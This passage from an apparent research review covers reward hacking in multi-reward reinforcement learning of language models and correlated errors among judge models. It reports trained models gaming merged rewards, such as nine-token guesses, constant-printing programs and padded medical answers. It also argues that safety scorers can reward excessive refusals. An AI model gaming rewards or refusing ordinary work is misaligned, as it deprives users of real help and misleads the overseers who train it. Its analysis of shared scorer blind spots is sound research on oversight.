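Suppose the rule averages the two scores, with $c = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$. Shortcuts then earn 0.55 and real attempts earn 0.505, although shortcuts are correct 10% of the time and real attempts are correct 91% of the time.

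Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update then moves all the probability to the shortcut, whatever the starting policy. In a simulation with these values, the policy began with 45% real attempts and 5% shortcuts. The true reward rose while real attempts became more common, then fell as shortcuts replaced them. A gamed reward usually produces this curve, but here neither scorer made a mistake. Shortcuts reached 99% after about 10,000 updates, while some other settings needed a million, so the theorem predicts the eventual result of training but not how long it takes.

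The result also holds for Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It holds only partly for MO-GRPO, which standardizes each score separately. In the same simulation, the policy trained with MO-GRPO also ended up taking shortcuts when $c$ was 0.1, but it kept making real attempts when $c$ was 0.2.

Whether the outcome is bad depends on how much people value correctness relative to brevity. If correctness is worth $w_1$ and brevity $w_2$, real attempts are better whenever $p\,w_1 > w_2$. With equal weights, a short wrong answer scores the same as a long correct one. Someone who valued the two equally would not object to the shortcut, but for anyone who prefers the correct answer, the obvious remedy is to give brevity a smaller weight.

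### Why a small weight may not help

Suppose the reward is 1 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity. On a hard problem, GRPO samples four answers, none correct and one short. The table compares this group with one where a single answer is correct and none is short.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.025, −0.025, −0.025, +0.075 |
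| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 |

The short wrong answer gets the same advantage as the correct one. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, and would cancel even a weight of 0.001. Groups without a correct answer are common on hard problems. If each answer has a 10% chance of being correct, 43% of groups of eight contain none.

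In simulations with $c = 0$ and $p = 0.9$, any brevity weight below the correctness weight was safe. With $p = 0.3$ and a policy that began with 60% shortcuts, the shortcut won even when the brevity weight was a thousandth of the correctness weight. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so one brevity weight may not suit them all.

Dropping the division restores the effect of the weight, as the last column shows. In the two-score model, the shortcut then wins only if brevity's weight, relative to correctness, is greater than $p$. With a weight of 0.1, it wins only on problems where $p$ is below 10%. Li and colleagues tried Dr. GRPO in real training only with equal weights, so their experiments don't show how well this simple remedy works.

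### What happened in training

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on hard math problems for 500 steps. The main score depended on whether the final answer was correct, and an extra score gave 1 point to answers under 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of held-out problems that a model solves at least once in four tries. Their method is called Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG).

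| Reward | pass@4 | Average length (tokens) | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

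Under every rule except TAG, the merged reward produced a policy that skips the reasoning and writes a guess, which is right about a fifth of the time. That is better than the original model, which often hit the 512-token limit before finishing, but far worse than a model trained on correctness alone.

The similar rows have different causes. With the equal-weight sum, guessing earns more, since the guessing policy averages 0.60 and the TAG policy would average 0.57. This is multi-reward hacking as defined above. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the guessing policy averages 0.28, while the policy trained on correctness alone would average 0.47. With the minimum, the guessing policy earns 0.205 and the TAG policy would earn 0.332. These last two merged rewards rank the better policies higher, but training failed to reach those policies.

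The theorem does not apply to the minimum either, because the minimum gives no reward for brevity alone. But it also gives no reward for a long correct answer, so the policy gets no credit for learning to solve problems before it learns to solve them briefly.

The Lagrangian run is the clearest sign that a policy can get stuck guessing. The run raised the weight on brevity until at least half the answers were short, and then the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps. Training then rewarded correctness alone, yet the policy still ended up guessing. A policy that writes only nine-token guesses never produces a full solution, so the optimizer has no successful one to reinforce. A light KL penalty didn't prevent this, and a heavy one prevented most of the learning.

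A second added reward gave a point for negative final answers, which are correct for about 5% of the problems. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B gave a negative answer every time and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. Weighting correctness at 0.9 and negative answers at 0.1 prevented the collapse in that model (0.616) but not in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B (0.040). A 30-billion-parameter model trained with equal weights kept up with one trained only on correctness for most of the run, but then its accuracy collapsed to 4.4%.

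In programming, a bonus for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350. Some programs printed a constant without reading their input.

These failures are severe, but the extra rewards are artificial and very easy to earn. Rewarding brevity did less damage to other models. The 30-billion-parameter model reached 57.9% accuracy with equal weights, compared with 70.8% when trained on correctness alone. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.6% when trained on correctness alone, and kept between 55% and 62% under the equal-weight sum and the minimum because it learned to fit some reasoning into the length limit.

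### Making one score a gate for the others

TAG gives credit for extras only when an answer satisfies one trusted score, which the method calls the anchor. An anchor should be a check that developers can rely on whatever the other scorers do, such as a comparison with a known correct answer. TAG selects it in three steps:

1. Train a separate copy of the starting model on each score alone, for 300 steps.
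2. Measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model.
3. Choose the score whose copy moved least, then discard the copies.

The measure of movement is the reverse KL divergence per token:

$$D_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\big[\log \pi_k(y) - \log \pi_0(y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\big[\text{length of } y\big]}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the copy trained on score $k$ and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The average is over the copy's own answers. If the copy writes bare guesses that the starting model almost never wrote, $\log \pi_0(y)$ is very low and $D_k$ is large. On Qwen3-4B, $D_k$ was 4.18 for the brevity copy and 1.01 for the correctness copy, so correctness became the anchor.

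Averaging over the starting model's answers instead would miss the guesses, because that model rarely writes them. By that measure, the brevity copy moved only 0.15 and the correctness copy moved 0.68, so brevity would have won.

Training then starts again from the original model with the reward

$$r = a \cdot \frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k s_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

where $a$ is the anchor score, the $s_k$ are the extras, and the $\lambda_k$ set how much the extras matter. With one extra and $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. A group with no correct answers now has four equal rewards and therefore no effect on the policy. Li and colleagues prove that, with correctness as the anchor, GRPO's average update moves the two-score policy to real attempts from any starting point, provided that $c$ is below 1 and $p$ is above zero.

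In training, TAG's answers were 44% shorter than those from correctness-only training, but its pass@4 was about five points lower. The gate accounts for most of this. Liu and colleagues had already had some success giving a length reward only to correct answers. Developers who know that correctness matters most can skip the selection step.

The selection step needs at least one score without a rare shortcut, and a small movement doesn't prove that a score is trustworthy. For example, a broken scorer that gave every answer the same rating would leave its copy unchanged and be selected. TAG also assumes that one score should take priority, and Li and colleagues leave the case of several equally important scores to future work. Correctness was selected as the anchor in all their tests, so they never tested a bad choice of anchor.

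### Different score profiles with the same reward

The extra scores in the next experiment are closer to what developers use. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. The length score deducts points only above 2,800 tokens, out of a maximum of 3,000, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning.

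Between steps 35 and 40, the reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length scores must therefore have risen from about 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2, as the policy learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were wrong.

Yuan and colleagues call this reward-profile collapse. If answers are scored on correctness, format and length, a correct answer that breaks the format and length rules scores (1, 0, 0), and a wrong answer that follows only the format rule scores (0, 1, 0). Both earn a total reward of 1, so the optimizer treats them the same. A wrong answer that follows both rules earns 2, more than the correct answer that breaks them. As these wrong answers become common, groups contain fewer correct answers to learn from.

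Their remedy is to change the weights during training. For each score $i$, the method keeps running estimates of its average $\mu_i$, its spread $\sigma_i$ and its recent change $\Delta_i$. It then computes

$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \quad V_i = 1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}, \quad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i), \quad w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

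where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the averages, $K$ is the number of scores, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\text{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$ keeps the result positive. The weight rises if a score is lower than the others, unstable, or no longer improving.

Suppose each score is either 0 or 1, and the averages are steady at 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 each for format and length. With the default settings, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.73 and the other two get about 0.14 each. The short, tidy, wrong answer now gets a reward of 0.27, and the correct but untidy one gets 2.73.

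The table gives averages over three sets of math problems.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Training with equal weights made the model worse at math than it was before. Adaptive weights reversed the damage and added almost five points, but lowered the format and length scores by about a quarter. Yuan and colleagues explain that harder problems need longer reasoning, so more answers reach the length limit before they close the required tags. On the hardest set, only 42.7% of answers had the right format, which would be a serious problem for software that has to read the output. The loss of format varies by model, and another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved from 15.9% to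 18.6% accuracy with hardly any.

The gain over the untrained model is less certain than the gain over equal weights. The main results come from single runs, and accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% across the method's other settings, with the default settings scoring highest. Accuracy with equal weights also depended on the optimizer. It was 37.5% with GRPO, 52.5% with GDPO, which standardizes each score separately, and 54.3% with PPO, which doesn't compare answers within a group. This fits the idea that GRPO's handling of the merged reward causes part of the damage.

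Yuan and colleagues also tested two settings without exact math answers. In one, the model answered questions from three supplied passages and earned separate scores for correctness and citations. In the other, it answered general requests, and ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 outputs, scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

| Setting and model | Score | Untrained | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
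|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, Qwen3-4B | Correctness | 37.1 | 38.4 | 43.7 |
| | Citations | 48.4 | 63.7 | 74.6 |
| Citations, Llama-3.1-8B | Correctness | 33.7 | 37.4 | 65.7 |
| | Citations | 46.8 | 81.0 | 85.4 |
| Open-ended, Qwen3-4B | Average of three | 57.9 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| Open-ended, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of three | 77.8 | 81.0 | 81.6 |

With equal weights, citations improved much more than correctness. In one example, the passages named the person the user had asked about, Rob Davies. The model cited the right passage and described his government department, but never gave his name. Adaptive weights improved citations and correctness for both models. Llama's correctness score on one question set rose from 21.7 before training to 65.3, but the same automatic check produced both the reward and this score, so an independent check would be useful.

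The open-ended setting most closely resembles a combination of factuality and helpfulness scorers, and equal weights worked well in it. The three scores tended to rise together, so adaptive weights had little to correct. This is only partly reassuring, because the same network produced all the scores and evaluated the results.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes training an image generator on two scores, one for how much people would like the picture and one for how faithfully it follows the request. Training on either score alone made the other worse, but standardizing the scores separately and then combining them improved both.

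Adaptive weighting gives a lagging score more weight whether or not the score deserves it. A noisy scorer that rates nearly everything low would get a large weight, so training would optimize more strongly for a faulty measure. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method corrects imbalance but doesn't check the scorers themselves.

### Compensation among rubric criteria

Rubrics have the same weakness when the reward just adds up points for each item. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this on medical questions, where one missed decision can matter more than thirty pieces of sensible advice. During training, Qwen3-4B earned points for each rubric item it satisfied. Its rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, but a language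 model applies them. These criteria were not used in training.

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was not to bury the referral in text.

An experiment that involved no training shows why. The researchers made small edits to the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it. Merely rephrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so the deletion was barely detectable.

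The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the items into two to five groups that match the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it satisfies every item in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose a group contains a reminder to drink water and a difficult decision that the model gets right 20% of the time. If the two are independent, including the reminder raises the average reward only a fifth as much as it would if the group's points depended on the reminder alone.

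| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of all items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items, grouped so that all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One judge scores the whole list at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

The fourth row is the most informative because it uses the same items as the sum and changes only how they are merged. That change recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while making answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing. Strict grouping isn't essential, since partial credit and a single judge reading the whole list did equally well. The single judge's result also counts against the idea that separate scores are better in themselves.

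None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to 54.1. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so answers can still score higher by including more material, and the model trained with it wrote answers about three times as long as the original model's. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset, without any reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3 but lowered scores on medical exam questions and a science test.

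The effect of adding up items varies by domain. The same kind of reward lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't explain the improvement in writing.

### An agent with a five-part reward

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure in a 4-billion-parameter search agent, which looks up information before answering. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The agent gained points for word overlap with the correct answer (F1) and for words that appeared in the retrieved passages. It lost points for using many tool calls, repeating searches and writing malformed calls.

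At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent was making about one search per question and its grounding score was around 88%, so it looked efficient and its answers looked well supported.

Verma says reward and accuracy diverged at step 1302, when answers became far too long and training collapsed, but these figures show that accuracy had started falling well before then. Doubling the maximum length only delayed the collapse to step 1416.

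Verma's remedy also makes correctness a gate:

$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1) \times (\text{grounding reward} - \text{penalties})$$

The factor $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when $F_1$ is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Unlike a yes-or-no gate, it gives partly correct answers some credit for good behavior. It also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so an agent that is going to fail can make twenty useless searches first without lowering its reward. If nearly every answer is wrong, the factor is almost always 0 and the policy learns little, so Verma suggests starting with imitation or easier tasks.

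An agent trained on F1 alone, without the extra scores, searched excessively, and its training collapsed around step 600. Training on the ungated sum lasted longer, though results declined. Correctness alone was the safe choice in Li and colleagues' experiments, but this agent needed the extra scores to keep learning. Verma suggests that several different scores can keep providing a signal after one of them stops improving. This evidence is weaker than that from the other studies because it comes from one project, whose early evaluations sometimes used only about 36 questions per dataset.

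### Whether safety would behave the same way

These studies don't include a safety scorer in training, and Yuan and colleagues leave safety to future work, so the following is inference. A model can easily raise its safety score by refusing, just as it can easily shorten its answers by guessing. If no answer in a group is helpful and one is slightly safer, GRPO will favor the safer one as strongly as if safety had a large weight, even when its weight is small.

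The two-score theorem doesn't carry over directly, though, because it assumes that the shortcut achieves both goals as often as a real attempt does, and a bare refusal is almost never helpful. Suppose the reward averages helpfulness and safety. A refusal earns 0.5. A real attempt earns 1 if it is both helpful and safe, and otherwise averages, say, 0.25. Refusing then scores higher only when the model's attempts are both helpful and safe less than a third of the time. On this reasoning, excessive refusals should appear mainly on requests the model struggles to handle well, and rarely on ordinary questions.

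A gate could help, but the choice of anchor matters a lot. The table compares TAG's formula, using $\lambda = 1$, with multiplying the two scores, as OpenAI did for safe-completion.

| Answer | Helpfulness as anchor | Safety as anchor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Helpful but dangerous | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With helpfulness as the anchor, a dangerous answer scores higher than a refusal, which is clearly wrong. Using safety as the anchor gives a sensible order, but a policy that can't yet help safely would learn to refuse first and might get stuck there, as the math model got stuck on guessing. Multiplying the scores avoids rewarding refusals, but when both scores are simply 0 or 1, it treats refusals as no better than dangerous answers. Graded scores like OpenAI's would let the policy get past both problems.

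## When scorers make the same mistakes

No merging rule can penalize a bad answer unless at least one scorer gives it a low score. Under premise 4, the scorers make mistakes on different outputs, so when one misses a fault, another can catch it. How well this protects the reward depends on how often the scorers miss the same fault, which can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

Suppose three factuality scorers each pass 10% of false answers, and the system rejects an answer if any of them objects. If their mistakes are independent, all three pass a false answer 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that a common cause, such as a confident tone, makes all three pass the same 5% of false answers. If each scorer also misses about 5.3% of the remaining answers on its own, its total is still 10%. But the share that all three miss is now

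$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 5.0\%,$$

which is fifty times higher. A policy that tries many answers needs only one of them to get through:

| Check | False answers missed | Chance that at least one of 64 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 10% | 99.9% |
| Three scorers, independent mistakes | 0.1% | 6.2% |
| Three scorers, common cause | 5.0% | 96.3% |

With the common cause, two extra scorers add almost no protection against 64 tries.

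The last row assumes that the common cause affects each answer separately. It could instead affect whole questions, for example if all three scorers pass anything written in a language they handle badly. The scorers would then pass every false answer on 5% of questions and very few on the rest, and the chance would average about 6% over all questions. Optimization therefore gains most from shared mistakes that depend on how the answer is written, because the policy controls that.

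### The effective number of scorers

Most systems average scores instead of rejecting an answer at the first objection. Let $J$ scorers rate the same quality, with errors that average zero and each have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two scorers' errors. The variance of the mean error adds up $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances and divides by $J^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\big[1+(J-1)\rho\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

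$J_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of scorers, is the number of independent scorers whose average would be as noisy as the average of the actual scorers. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula to work out how much less they learn from several neighbors than from people chosen separately.

| Correlation | 3 scorers | 9 scorers | 100 scorers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | None |
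| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The third row uses a measured correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The models got between 28% and 36% of the pairs wrong, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so

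$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those, so a developer who trusted only unanimous verdicts would still have been wrong 9% of the time.

The majority vote got 72.0% right, and the best single model got 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the vote trailed the best model by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the models by their accuracy barely helped. The finding also held on RewardBench's pairs of answers, a task much closer to scoring for training. The effective number there was 1.99, and the vote got 92.7% right, against 95.5% for the best model. But a developer needs some correct labels to know which model is best, and a vote protects against choosing a poor one.

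Some of the errors may not be real. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and a model that sides with 40 of the 100 people is counted as wrong. Ambiguity can't explain everything, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are also now old. Most importantly for premise 4, all nine models answered the same question, so they were an ensemble rather than a panel of specialists.

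### Where the formula stops applying

The effective number describes the noise in an average. It can badly underestimate how often every scorer misses. In the example with the common cause, the correlation between two scorers' misses is 0.47. Treating the group as $J_{\text{eff}}$ independent scorers, each with a 10% miss rate, gives these estimates:

| Scorers | Effective number | Estimated joint misses | Actual joint misses |
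|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.54 | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 2.09 | 0.8% | 5.0% |

Adding scorers lowers the estimate, but the common cause still gets 5% of false answers past all of them.

A better formula based on the same correlation wouldn't solve this. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for three or more models, the individual error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail. Three scorers with 10% miss rates and pairwise correlations of 0.47 could all miss the same answer from 0.5% to 5.3% of the time, depending on whether the misses shared by each pair fall on different answers or the same ones.

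Chen measured the gap on MATH-500, a set of math problems, with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Its prediction was accurate for two models but increasingly too low as more were included. Seventeen problems is a small sample, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a common cause would produce a gap in this direction.

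Task format also affected how often the models failed together. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, but when the same questions required a free response, there were 10 that every model got wrong. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often scorers fail together on open-ended work, partly because some model in a large group will guess correctly.

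Developers usually measure the error correlation $\rho$ on ordinary answers, but training moves the policy toward answers that the scorers overrate. The scorers' errors on those answers may be much more alike. If so, a correlation of 0.1 before training would be a poor guide to the correlation later on.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared mistake

A developer might hope to detect trouble by watching for disagreement between scorers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this fails. Suppose each scorer's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$, all independent of one another. Let $D$ be the variance of the scores that one answer receives. Then

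$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\text{Var}(u).$$

Averaging scorers shrinks the individual part of their errors but not the shared part. Disagreement between scorers depends only on the individual part. The table compares two groups of nine scorers whose members are equally accurate on their own.

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Variance of the mean error |
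|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The group that disagrees nine times as much is far more reliable. *Judging the Judges* (2026), on training with rubric judges, warns that removing answers on which judges disagree could discard cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss.

Afrin and Shihab then prove a stricter limit. No calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish accurate scores from scores that all contain the same error. If three scorers each give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three overrate it by 3 points. The scores are the same in both cases, and this holds for any pattern of shared errors across any number of answers. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs an anchor from outside the group or an extra assumption about the errors.

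If a developer uses a stronger judge as the anchor and that judge's ratings contain noise with variance $\tau^2$, the estimated shared variance rises by $\tau^2$, even if the scorers share no error. Comparing the scores with two anchors removes this distortion, provided the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the scorers' errors. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, two learned judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. Developers most need a learned anchor for open-ended prompts, because these have no exact check.

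Logic can supply the extra assumption for some factual claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ask two models about pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, and the developer can tell this without knowing which statement is true.

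They tried this on 15 open-weight models. On three of their datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% was false. The check misses the remaining errors because two models that both wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller" are as consistent as two models that are right. It therefore gives a minimum for shared error. It would be an easy test for factuality scorers, but it offers little for helpfulness, where few judgments come in pairs in which exactly one is true.

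### How much averaging still helps

Shared errors limit what an ensemble can do without making it useless. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected amount by which the ensemble overrates the winner of a best-of-$n$ search. If large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the bound is

$$\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}(\bar e)\,\ln n}$$

plus any constant error that affects all answers to the prompt equally. With 64 candidates and $\sigma = 1$, it is 2.88 points for one scorer, 1.95 for nine scorers with a correlation of 0.391, and 0.96 for nine independent scorers. These are ceilings, so actual errors may be much smaller. The bound also doesn't cover a policy that keeps adapting to the scorers, unless their errors stay as well-behaved on the new answers as on the old.

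They also audited real scorers on math problems from GSM8K. A very small model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, five fixed scorers rated them, and each merging rule selected one answer. The table gives the results on 120 test problems.

| Rule | Correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single scorer | 7.5% |
| Plain mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
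| Weights based on how errors vary together | 10.8% |
| CARE, a method that models shared causes of error | 9.2% |
| Perfect selection | 36.7% |

No rule reliably beat the plain mean, and the three that did better were ahead by only one problem. Taking the minimum score can change the winner completely when scorers rate different qualities, but here all five rated the same quality.

Using all five scorers helped a little. The ensemble selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single scorer did, averaged across the five, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. It reduced the overrating of the selected answers more clearly than it improved their quality. The audit is small and the generator was weak, with only about 3% of its answers correct. Still, the gap between 10% and the 36.7% available shows that these scorers missed many correct answers, whichever rule combined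 them.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove when a large ensemble of reward models would prevent gaming. They assume that a developer draws $n$ reward models independently from the same source, for example by repeating a training run with different random seeds. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward model from that source and $r^*$ the true reward. As $n$ grows, ideal optimization against the mean of the $n$ models approaches the true reward that optimizing against $\bar r$ would achieve, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $\bar r = r^*$, the ensemble removes gaming in the limit. If every model from the source tends to overrate padded answers, $\bar r$ does too, and a larger ensemble reproduces that preference more exactly.

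The damage from such a preference depends on the KL penalty, the term that discourages the policy from drifting. With penalty factor $\lambda$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose every scorer gives padded answers one undeserved point. A padded answer then becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to an equally good plain one when $\lambda = 1$, and 55 times as likely when $\lambda = 0.25$, however many scorers there are. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles, so we can tell from their theorem what to look for, but not how often real reward models come close to being unbiased.

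### Errors that cross company lines

An obvious way to reduce shared errors is to use scorers from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often such models make the same mistakes. They first compared 71 models that had answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

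More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after accounting for shared developers. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 2 points, and a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. On the second, sharing a developer and sharing an architecture each raised it by about 7 points, and accuracy mattered less. Using scorers from different developers therefore probably helps, but how much varies.

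Agreement on wrong answers can easily exceed a random-choice baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. On the legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was correct on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

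Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. They compared only models from different developers, and the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others. Every judge favored models similar to itself, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

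This second finding matters for training because a policy and its scorers are often built from similar models. If the policy already produces a myth and its scorers rate it as true, the reward will reinforce the myth without any search for a weakness in the scorers.

Gorbett and colleagues measured what mixing model families achieves when two models check the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

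$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, were used to read each model's verdict. With one kind of probe, pairs of models from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs within a family, but their shared acceptance of false claims was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families, but shared acceptance was slightly higher.

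The formula shows why accuracy often matters more than low correlation. If two scorers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 3.3%, while halving each scorer's error rate reduces it to 2.0%. More accurate models may also make more similar mistakes, but the correlation would have to reach 0.84 to cancel the gain from halving the error rates.

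### Whether specialists err more independently

All this evidence comes from models that judge the same thing. Advocates of specialist scorers could argue that factuality and safety scorers check for different faults, so their errors should have different causes.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied reward models that favor long answers and found that a harmlessness model did not. Its scores correlated at about −0.3 with length, and training on it alone didn't make answers longer. A harmlessness scorer like this one would therefore partly offset a helpfulness scorer that overrates padding. But this effect is largely accidental. Short answers often score as harmless because many of them are refusals, so a combined reward could discourage padding and encourage refusals at the same time.

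Other qualities seem to overlap more. ArmoRM's ratings mostly tracked verbosity before its developers corrected for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that in one rubric-based training setup, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria based on whether something is present in the answer, and that longer answers met more of them. Separate scorers for completeness, factual coverage and helpfulness could all reward length if their developers wrote the criteria that way.

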